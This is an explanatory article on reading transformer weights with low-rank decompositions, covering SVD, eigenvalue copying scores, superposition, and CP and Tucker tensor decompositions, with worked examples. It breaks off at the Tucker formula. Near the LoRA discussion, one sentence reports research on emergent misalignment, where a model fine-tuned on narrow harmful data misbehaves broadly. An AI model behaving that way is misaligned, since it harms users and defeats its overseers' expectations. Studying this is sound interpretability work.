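# Reading trained neural networks with low-rank tensor decompositions: SVD, CP, Tucker and tensor networks

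## What is being decomposed when someone reads a network this way?

A low-rank tensor decomposition rewrites a large array of numbers as a sum or product of smaller, simpler arrays. The best-known kinds are the singular value decomposition (SVD), which works on matrices, and the CP decomposition, the Tucker decomposition and tensor networks, which also work on arrays with more than two indices. Engineers use them to compress language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, use them to interpret the arrays in which a trained network stores what it has learned. Training sets the values in these arrays, and a single entry means almost nothing by itself. If such an array splits into simpler parts, some of the parts may correspond to a concept or to a step in an algorithm. Whether they do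 depends partly on which of several possible arrays one decomposes.

### Arrays, contraction and rank

A vector is a list of numbers, such as $x = (1, 4)$, and a matrix is a rectangular grid of them. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives another vector. This operation is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. Each index is called a mode, and the number of indices is the tensor's order, so a vector has order one, a matrix order two, and a stack of equal-sized matrices order three. Strictly, tensors are abstract multilinear maps, but Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, points out that the two descriptions agree once you choose a basis.

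The outer product builds a larger array by multiplying every entry of one vector with every entry of another. With $a = (1, 3)$ and $b = (2, 1)$ it gives

$$a b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying this matrix to $x = (1, 4)$ gives $(6, 18)$, which is 6 times $a$, and the 6 is the dot product of $b$ with $x$. A matrix of this kind can only measure its input along one direction, $b$, and output a multiple of one direction, $a$. A third vector $c = (1, 5)$ extends the construction to order three, with entries $a_i b_j c_k$. This gives the grid above and a second grid whose entries are five times as large. The entry at position (2, 1, 2) is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. Arrays built from one vector per mode are rank-one terms, the simplest parts in all these decompositions.

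Contraction pairs modes of equal length in two tensors, sums over the matched indices, and leaves the other modes free (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). Dot products and matrix products are both contractions. Contracting the second mode of the order-three example with $x$ gives a matrix with rows (6, 30) and (18, 90).

The rank of an array is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. The matrix $ab^\top$ has rank one. Changing its bottom-right entry from 3 to 4 raises the rank to two, because the second column is no longer half the first. The rank of a matrix is also the number of independent directions that its outputs can take, and it is easy to compute. The same definition applies to higher-order tensors, but computing the rank of a general tensor is NP-hard. Higher-order tensors can also be too large to store in full. One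 with ten modes of length 100 has $10^{20}$ entries, so in practice people store such tensors only as contractions of small tensors.

### One pass through a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a vector of 768 numbers at each token position, and twelve layers with twelve attention heads each (Taylor).

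That vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a column of a learned matrix $W_E$, and every layer adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Since layers only ever add, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention heads and MLP layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built much of the current vocabulary on this observation. One consequence is that any two layers have a direct linear connection, however far apart they sit: the output matrix of the earlier one times the input matrix of the later one, a product that they call virtual weights.

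Attention heads move information between positions. Each has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and what it adds at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The head computes these weights by scaling the scores $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$ by a constant and applying softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. A language model also blocks attention to later tokens. In these formulas, the four matrices act only in pairs. The QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, sets the attention scores, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, sets what the head copies from an attended token.

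Both products have low rank by construction. If a model's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each head has 64, then $W_V$ is a 64 × 1,024 matrix that maps the stream to 64 numbers, and $W_O$ is a 1,024 × 64 matrix that maps those numbers back to 1,024 dimensions. Their product $W_O W_V$ is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it is a sum of 64 outer products, each pairing a column of $W_O$ with the matching row of $W_V$. The same limit applies to $W_Q^\top W_K$. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order, inserts a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The head then has a different QK matrix at each distance, each still of rank at most 64.

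The head's behavior depends on $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through their product, the OV matrix. For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_O$ by $W_O M^{-1}$ and $W_V$ by $M W_V$ leaves the product unchanged, although every number in both matrices may change. The separate factors are therefore partly an accident of training, but this arbitrariness does not affect the OV matrix.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by one matrix, applies an activation function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In GPT-2, the first matrix expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second returns it to 768. Many newer models use a gated version, which computes two expanded vectors, applies the activation function to only one, and multiplies the two entry by entry. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$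 converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Where linearity stops

Without nonlinear steps, a stack of matrix layers would reduce to one matrix, leaving little to reverse-engineer. Transformers are nonlinear in a few places, and researchers can work around some of these better than others.

Softmax makes attention weights a nonlinear function of the residual stream. To avoid this nonlinearity, Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record the attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLP layers, the output scores are then a linear function of the tokens, apart from normalisation. This linear description is exact for the recorded input, but it doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

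Normalisation is a smaller problem. Before each layer takes its input, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, divides by a measure of its spread, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Apart from the division, these steps amount to a fixed linear map plus a constant, so they can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division remains as a single scale factor that varies with the input. According to Elhage and colleagues, this makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different sets of layers.

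Activation functions are the main obstacle. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, whereas ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, so the output for a sum is not the sum of the outputs. No comparably simple freezing trick gets around this, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that MLP layers should be studied through their individual neurons instead. Tarasov and colleagues estimate that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so the algebra of OV and QK matrices covers the smaller part of the network.

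### The arrays people choose

| What someone decomposes | Example, with GPT-2 sizes |
|---|---|
| One weight matrix | An MLP layer's first matrix, 3,072 × 768 |
| A product of weight matrices | One head's OV matrix, 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| A stack of matrices | The twelve OV matrices of one layer, 768 × 768 × 12 |
| The weights of a whole network | All layers joined by contraction, which is exact only if nothing nonlinear stands between them |
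| Recorded activations | The residual stream at one layer over 10,000 tokens, 10,000 × 768 |

The last row differs from the others because weights can be read as soon as training ends, without running the model on any input. Reading them can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Elhage and colleagues found an example in one-layer models without MLP layers. An attention head in these models scores (earlier word, current word) pairs with its QK matrix and (earlier word, next word) pairs with its OV matrix, but it cannot score all three words jointly. If it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They call these errors bugs and report seeing them often in the weights.

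Weights alone don't show which inputs occur. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and the second by 1. The first coordinate has the larger weight, but the 10 has no effect if that coordinate is zero in every vector that reaches the matrix. Redundancy can also make weights misleading, since a head can have a weight of zero for some function merely because another head already performs it.

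Activations, the vectors a network computes as it runs, show what happens inside the network, but only on the text the researcher fed in. Decomposing the same model's activations on Python code and on legal contracts will generally give different main directions. If a direction is absent, the network may lack that representation, or nothing in the dataset may have activated it.

### Features and superposition

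A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect how that concept shows up in behaviour. Most work also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

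The architecture does not give the residual stream any preferred directions. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that acts on it is rotated to match, the coordinates change but the model computes the same function. MLP neurons do have preferred axes, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, but many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

Superposition is one explanation for that: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which compressed a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and were trained to recover the list through a ReLU. When there were five features, each active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the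 rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two. Five directions can fit in a plane by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, a picture that *Math for AI safety* (2026) also uses.

The pentagon shows why it matters that features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have dot product 0.31, while the other pairs have dot product −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the remaining two. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and applying the ReLU leaves only feature 1 above zero. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each has a readout of 0.19, which the same steps reduce to zero, while feature 2, which is inactive, has a readout of 0.62 and stays above zero. Such errors are tolerable if they are very rare. High-dimensional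 spaces also have room for far more nearly orthogonal directions than a plane, because the number of directions that are orthogonal to within any fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension.

Researchers disagree about how far real language models use superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts as direct evidence the success of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Barez and colleagues argue that superposition "remains a hypothesis" in large models, since dictionary methods can recover readable features even where there is no superposition, and neurons can respond to several things without it. Their caution seems right, because the researcher sets the size of the dictionary in advance, usually at several times the number of dimensions, so recovering more directions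 than dimensions is weak evidence of superposition. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that overlap between related features may be meaningful and not just interference, because it lets a network generalise what it learns about one feature to neighbouring features. Whether or not the overlap is meaningful, a method that requires mutually orthogonal parts can find at most 768 of them in a 768-dimensional space, and they cannot all line up with the network's features if those features overlap.

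### Exact, readable, used

The statement "this part of the matrix copies place names" involves several claims that need different evidence. The first is about arithmetic. A decomposition is exact if its parts combine to give the original array entry for entry, and if small terms were dropped, the claim is about the size of the error. Anyone can check this without a dataset, but the check shows very little about what the parts mean. With the matrix $M$ above, for example, $W_O W_V$ and $(W_O M^{-1})(M W_V)$ are equally exact but have different parts.

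To judge whether a part is legible to humans, a researcher typically lists the tokens it responds to most or promotes most, and looks for a theme. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes legibility from faithfulness, which means that an explanation tracks the computation the model actually uses, and from coverage, which means that the explanation holds beyond the few examples that suggested it. A part can be legible even if the model doesn't use it, and parts the model does use can be illegible, since networks may compute with concepts that people have no word for.

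Researchers can test causally whether the network uses a part by removing or changing it and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. If one rank-one term of an OV matrix copies place names, subtracting it should make predictions of place names worse and leave most other predictions unchanged. Causal tests can mislead, however. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which altering a subspace changed the output through a normally dormant parallel pathway, so the experimenters would have credited the wrong subspace. A part that the network uses may also seem unimportant if other components compensate for its removal.

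In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims needed. The papers commonly treated scores such as ablation effects as enough to establish those claims. In a second audit, two human coders found a similar pattern in thirty papers, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. This matters for decompositions because deleting almost any large piece of a weight matrix will hurt a model somewhere. An ablation therefore supports an interpretation only if it hurts the model where the interpretation predicts and deleting an arbitrary piece of the same size does not cause the same harm.

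## What does the SVD of a weight matrix determine?

Every weight matrix $W$, square or not, has a singular value decomposition:

$$W = U S V^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the read directions and the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the write directions. All of them have length one. The read directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the write directions. The singular values $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $S$ are positive and by convention run from largest to smallest, and their number $r$ is the rank of $W$. For an input $x$ this gives

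$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i .$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. If the input lies along $v_1$, only the first term contributes to the output, because $v_1$ is orthogonal to the other $v_i$.

We can find the terms one at a time. The first read direction, $v_1$, is the unit-length input for which $W$ produces the longest output. That output has length $\sigma_1$ and direction $u_1$. The next read direction, $v_2$, is the unit-length input orthogonal to $v_1$ that gives the longest output, and so on until every remaining input gives zero. The write directions are also orthogonal, although the procedure doesn't require this. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were not orthogonal, tilting $v_1$ slightly towards or away from $v_2$ would lengthen the output, but $v_1$ already gives the longest output possible.

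Dropping the terms with the smallest singular values leaves an approximation of lower rank. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank $k$ is closer to $W$ than the sum of the first $k$ terms. The error of this approximation is $\sqrt{\sigma_{k+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$ in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and $\sigma_{k+1}$ in the spectral norm (the length of the longest output a matrix can produce from an input of length one). Taylor notes that the theorem holds for any norm that stays the same when the input or output space is rotated.

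The squared Frobenius error also equals the average squared output error over random inputs whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Real residual streams don't have this distribution, so a component with a small singular value can matter a lot on real text. These norms also don't account for later layers. If a matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 1, dropping the last term keeps 99.2% of its squared Frobenius norm, but if the next layer uses only the output's component along $u_3$, the approximation removes everything that layer uses.

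### When eigenvalues are the better tool

An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Only a map from a space to itself can have eigenvectors, so GPT-2's 3,072 × 768 MLP matrix has an SVD but no eigenvectors. Unlike singular values, eigenvalues can be negative or complex, and eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. For a symmetric matrix, the eigendecomposition and the SVD nearly coincide, and the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

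For other square matrices, the singular values and eigenvalues can differ a lot. The 2 × 2 identity, its negative, and a rotation by 90° all have singular values 1 and 1, since none of them changes the length of any vector. Their eigenvalues are 1 and 1, −1 and −1, and $i$ and $-i$, respectively. So you can't tell from the singular values alone whether an OV matrix copies whatever the head attends to (the identity), suppresses it (its negative), or replaces each direction with a perpendicular one (the rotation).

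Elhage and colleagues (2021, Transformer Circuits Thread) used eigenvalues to look for copying heads. They multiplied a head's OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other, which gives a square matrix from attended tokens to next-token scores. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens, such as plural words or one word in several capitalisations, raises its own scores. Random matrices tend to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. They classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads because their eigenvalues were sufficiently positive, and reading the weights by hand led to the same conclusion.

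Researchers often summarize this evidence by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to a one-layer model with two heads. One head amplifies the tokens it attends to without rotating them, and the paper labels it a copying head. Half of the other head's OV eigenvalues are real and positive, and the rest are complex with negative real parts.

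A high score is good evidence of copying but not proof, as Elhage and colleagues warn. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its score is a perfect 1. But its top-left entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score. This can happen because the two eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are almost parallel.

Eigenvalues can also show how a head would act on its own output. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, found that 4% to 8% of heads in six language models have an OV matrix $T$ for which $T^2$ is close to a multiple of $T$. They scored this property from 0 to 1 and ran a control on all 7,304 heads of nine models. The control kept each head's singular values, the subspaces it reads from and writes to, and the angles between those subspaces, but scrambled how the head maps one subspace onto the other.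 The median score fell from 0.336 to about 0.0001. The singular values and subspaces alone therefore do not determine this property, but one can recover it from the full SVD by comparing the write directions with the read directions. A head can have this property without copying tokens.

### Signs, ties and near-ties

Flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the weight matrix unchanged, since $(-u_i)(-v_i)^\top = u_i v_i^\top$. The flip swaps the tokens that a write direction promotes most with the ones it suppresses most, so a label based on the promoted tokens may depend on which sign the software picked. The weights determine only that a positive amount of $v_i$ in the input produces a positive amount of $u_i$ in the output. Finding out which sign occurs in practice requires running the model on text.

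Equal singular values leave more freedom. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$, then for any 2 × 2 rotation $R$

$$\sigma\,[u_1\; u_2]\,[v_1\; v_2]^\top = \sigma\,\big([u_1\; u_2]R\big)\big([v_1\; v_2]R\big)^\top ,$$

because $RR^\top$ is the identity. The rotated vectors are still orthogonal, so they form an equally valid SVD. In that case $W$ determines the plane that the two read directions span, the plane that the write directions span, and the map between them, but no particular pair of directions within the planes.

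Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 1.01, 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its read directions. Adding 0.01 to the two entries that link the first and second coordinates turns the top read direction by 32°, but doesn't move the plane spanned by the top two directions. Adding 0.01 instead to the two entries that link the second and third coordinates tilts that plane by only about 0.6°.

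Wedin proved a general bound of this kind in 1972. If $E$ is the change to the matrix and $\lVert E \rVert$ its spectral norm, a slightly weakened form of the version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) is

$$\text{distance between old and new top-}k\text{ subspaces} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert E \rVert}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \lVert E \rVert},$$

for both the read and the write side, provided that $\lVert E \rVert$ is smaller than the gap $\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$. In the example, the gap below the top two directions is 0.9, and the bound comes to 0.016, or less than one degree. The gap below the top direction alone is 0.01, the same size as the change, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that direction.

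Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version of Wedin's theorem for any run of consecutive singular values. It requires gaps only at the two ends of the run, so the values inside can be arbitrarily close together. The gaps depend only on the singular values of the original matrix, whereas Wedin's statement also uses those of the changed matrix. These are worst-case results, and according to *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025), mathematicians have proved considerably better bounds for random changes to low-rank matrices.

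Before interpreting individual singular vectors of a weight matrix, it helps to check the gaps between its singular values. Suppose an attention head's matrix has 64 singular values spread between 8 and 10. The average gap is about 0.03, so a change with a spectral norm of 0.3% of the largest singular value could thoroughly mix neighbouring vectors. A simple test is to add a little noise to the matrix, recompute the SVD, and see which vectors barely change. For the vectors that do change, only their span is worth interpreting.

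Even when the singular values are distinct, the SVD of a weight matrix depends on the units of each coordinate. In a ReLU layer, one can double a row of the first matrix and its bias, then halve the matching column of the second matrix. The network still computes the same function, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), but the singular vectors of both matrices generally change. In an attention head, one can similarly change $W_O$ and $W_V$ without changing their product, the OV matrix, which is a good reason to take the SVD of the product rather than of either factor.

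### Two mechanisms that the SVD does not recover

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix contains two mechanisms of equal strength. One reads along $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and writes to the first output coordinate, $e_1$. The other reads along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and writes to the second output coordinate, $e_2$. Then

$$W = e_1 a_1^\top + e_2 a_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

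The eigenvectors of $WW^\top$ are the write directions of $W$, and the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$, 1.6 and 0.4, are the squared singular values of $W$. Multiplying each write direction by $W^\top$ and dividing by its singular value gives the matching read direction.

| Part | Reads | Strength | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism $a_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Mechanism $a_2$ | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 1) |
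| Larger SVD term | (0.894, 0.447) | 1.265 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Smaller SVD term | (0.447, −0.894) | 0.632 | (0.707, −0.707) |

The SVD's read directions are proportional to $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$. If $a_1$ responded to cooking words and $a_2$ to chemistry words, the larger term would look like "cooking and chemistry" and the smaller like "cooking as opposed to chemistry". Both terms would be easy to label, and the decomposition is exact, but neither term is one of the mechanisms that built the matrix.

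Truncation makes matters worse. The larger SVD term on its own is the best rank-one approximation of $W$, and it keeps 80% of the squared Frobenius norm:

$$1.265 \begin{pmatrix} 0.707 \\ 0.707 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.894 & 0.447 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (0, 1) triggers only the $a_2$ mechanism, and $W$ maps this input to (0, 0.8). The approximation maps it to (0.4, 0.4), so half of the output goes to the other mechanism's coordinate. Keeping one true mechanism and deleting the other would reproduce the kept mechanism exactly, but would raise the Frobenius error from 0.632 to 1.

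This outcome depends on the two mechanisms being equally strong. If the $a_1$ mechanism is three times as strong as the other, the top read direction lies only 3° from $a_1$, but the second must be orthogonal to the first and ends up 40° from $a_2$. The top singular vector can therefore nearly match the read direction of a dominant mechanism, while orthogonality pushes later singular vectors away from the read directions of weaker mechanisms that overlap with it.

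Orthogonal read directions don't necessarily make mechanisms easier to find. With $a_2 = (0, 1)$, $W$ is the identity matrix, both singular values are 1, and every rotation of the axes gives a valid SVD. The original mechanisms are among the valid answers, but the SVD doesn't distinguish them from the others. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ overlap even slightly, the SVD becomes unique again and gives their sum and difference, about 45° from either of them.

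### More mechanisms than directions

Those examples had as many mechanisms as dimensions. Under superposition there are more mechanisms than dimensions, so an SVD has too few terms to represent each one separately. The pentagon example from the previous section stores five features in two dimensions, using a 2 × 5 matrix whose columns point to the pentagon's corners. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats each column of such a matrix as a separate mechanism, because the network uses a column only when the corresponding input feature is active. This gives five rank-one mechanisms, but the matrix has rank two, so its SVD has only two terms. If the corners lie at distance 1 from the centre, both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. Because they are equal, the singular vectors can be rotated to give another valid SVD.

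The same limits apply to matrices of any size. The SVD of a rank-$r$ matrix gives at most $r$ read directions, all orthogonal. If a head with an OV matrix of rank 64 handles 200 overlapping features, the matrix's SVD cannot list them, but it can still find the 64-dimensional subspace through which the head reads them. Individual singular vectors may happen to line up with important features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) acknowledges that earlier work found interpretable structure with the SVD, but concludes that the method cannot identify mechanisms in superposition or mechanisms that span several layers.

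Parameter decomposition methods drop both limits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares its method, VPD, to an SVD with more parts than the matrix's rank, in which each part groups weights with similar causal effects later in the network. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), VPD split about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one parts. The drawback is that when a method allows more parts than the rank and doesn't require them to be orthogonal, infinitely many sets of parts add up to the same weights.

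### What another factorisation has to assume

This problem appears even when the number of parts equals the rank. As with $W_O$ and $W_V$, one can rewrite any factorisation $W = BA$ as $(BM^{-1})(MA)$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, without changing the number of parts. The SVD selects one of these factorisations by requiring orthogonality, which is mathematically convenient but isn't evidence of how the network organises its computation. Without the orthogonality requirement, some other assumption has to narrow the choice.

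Sparsity is a common candidate. In the two-mechanism example, suppose that each part writes to only one output coordinate. The only way to split $W$ is then by rows, and this recovers $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose instead that each part reads only one input coordinate. Now the only way is by columns:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

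Both splits are sparse and exact, and $W$ alone does not determine which is right. The row split is right here only because the example stipulated it. In a real network, we need a reason from outside $W$ to expect sparsity on one side, such as an activation function that acts on each output coordinate separately.

Non-negative matrix factorisation requires that the factors contain no negative numbers. This rules out the SVD of $W$, whose smaller term has negative entries in both vectors, but allows both the row split and the column split. Another approach is to look for directions along which activations vary independently from one input to the next. This is an assumption about the data, and the weights alone can't show whether such directions exist. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, every rotation of the axes gives independent coordinates,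 so the data don't single out one set of directions either. A third index can remove the ambiguity under fairly mild conditions, for example when the same two mechanisms appear with different strengths in several matrices.

For a matrix of rank one, $M$ is a single non-zero number, so the read and write directions are unique up to scale and sign. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) discusses this case for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a low-rank addition to it. Researchers have used rank-one additions as an interpretability tool because their directions are identifiable. But a single direction then has to represent everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and the paper cites earlier work in which its activations were only about as specific to a single concept as those of MLP neurons. Tracking the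 direction during training doesn't settle its meaning either. One group linked a rotation of the write direction to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave more broadly. Another group later found the same rotation with benign training data.

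## What do CP, Tucker and tensor networks expose that the SVD cannot?

In the two-mechanism example, the matrix $W$ alone could not reveal its mechanisms, $M_1 = e_1 a_1^\top$ and $M_2 = e_2 a_2^\top$. A second matrix that contains the same mechanisms in different proportions makes it possible to recover them. With $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ as before, let

$$W_1 = M_1 + M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = M_1 + 2M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

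Stacking the two matrices gives a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor whose indices specify the output coordinate, the input coordinate and the matrix.

### Recovering the mechanisms from two matrices

Let $E$ be the matrix whose columns are the write directions and $A$ the matrix whose columns are the read directions. Then $W_1 = EA^\top$ and $W_2 = E\,\mathrm{diag}(1,2)\,A^\top$, so multiplying $W_2$ by the inverse of $W_1$ cancels the read directions:

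$$W_2 W_1^{-1} = E\,\mathrm{diag}(1,2)\,E^{-1}.$$

The eigenvectors of this product are the write directions, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a mechanism's strength in $W_2$ to its strength in $W_1$. In numbers,

$$W_2 W_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, so the rows of $E^{-1}W_1$ are $a_1$ and $a_2$. The method also works when the write directions aren't orthogonal. If $M_2$ wrote to (0.6, 0.8) instead of $e_2$, the product would have rows (1, 0.75) and (0, 2), and its eigenvectors would be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

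This method goes by the names of simultaneous diagonalisation and Jennrich's algorithm. For a larger stack, *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) starts from two random weighted sums of the matrices, $T_a$ and $T_b$. The remaining steps, with $^+$ for the pseudoinverse (a version of the inverse that also exists for singular and non-square matrices), are:

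1. Take the eigenvectors of $T_a T_b^+$ with non-zero eigenvalues as the write directions.
2. Take the eigenvectors of $(T_a^+ T_b)^\top$ with non-zero eigenvalues as the read directions.
3. Pair each write direction with the read direction whose eigenvalue is the reciprocal of its own.
4. Solve a linear system for the strength of each pair in each matrix.

*Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) points out that the argument that these steps work also proves that the answer is unique. The proof requires the write directions and the read directions each to be a linearly independent set, and no two mechanisms to have strengths that are proportional across the stack. If $W_2$ were $2W_1$, for example, the product would be twice the identity, and every vector would be an eigenvector.

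Nearly proportional strengths are almost as bad. If $W_2$ were $M_1 + 1.01M_2$, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 1.01, and small errors could mix the eigenvectors, just as they mix singular vectors when singular values are nearly equal. *Complete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time and Polylogarithmic Precision* (2022) cites a proof that Jennrich's algorithm tolerates sufficiently small noise, and an analysis that found a class of closely related deterministic algorithms numerically unstable. For trained weights, it is therefore safer to use the output as a starting point for an optimiser than as the final answer.

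### CP: parts with a strength in every matrix

The example is a small case of the CP decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of $R$ rank-one terms:

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\,(b_r)_i\,(a_r)_j\,(c_r)_k .$$

For a stack of matrices, $b_r$ is a write direction, $a_r$ is a read direction, and $c_r$ is a list of strengths, one per matrix. All the matrices share the same pairs of directions and differ only in the strengths. In the example, the two lists of strengths are (1, 1) and (1, 2). The smallest $R$ that reproduces the tensor exactly is its rank, also called its CP rank.

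A CP decomposition with $R$ terms takes $R(I_1 + \dots + I_N)$ numbers to store for a tensor with mode lengths $I_1, \dots, I_N$, if each scale $\lambda_r$ is absorbed into one of its term's vectors. The stack of twelve OV matrices from one GPT-2 layer has about 7.1 million entries, and each CP term for it takes 1,548 numbers to store.

*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates the gain with exam results. Suppose each student's score in each subject depends on the student's verbal and quantitative ability. You generally can't work out which student has the best quantitative ability from one table of scores, because several pairs of abilities fit it equally well. You can identify that student from separate tables for written and oral exams, provided the two abilities matter in different proportions in the two formats.

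CP still does not determine the order of the terms or the scale of each vector within a term. As with the SVD, flipping the signs of any two vectors in the same term leaves that term unchanged.

### Tucker: subspaces and a core

The Tucker decomposition multiplies a small core tensor $G$ by one matrix per mode:

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3} G_{pqs}\,U_{ip}\,V_{jq}\,Z_{ks}.$$

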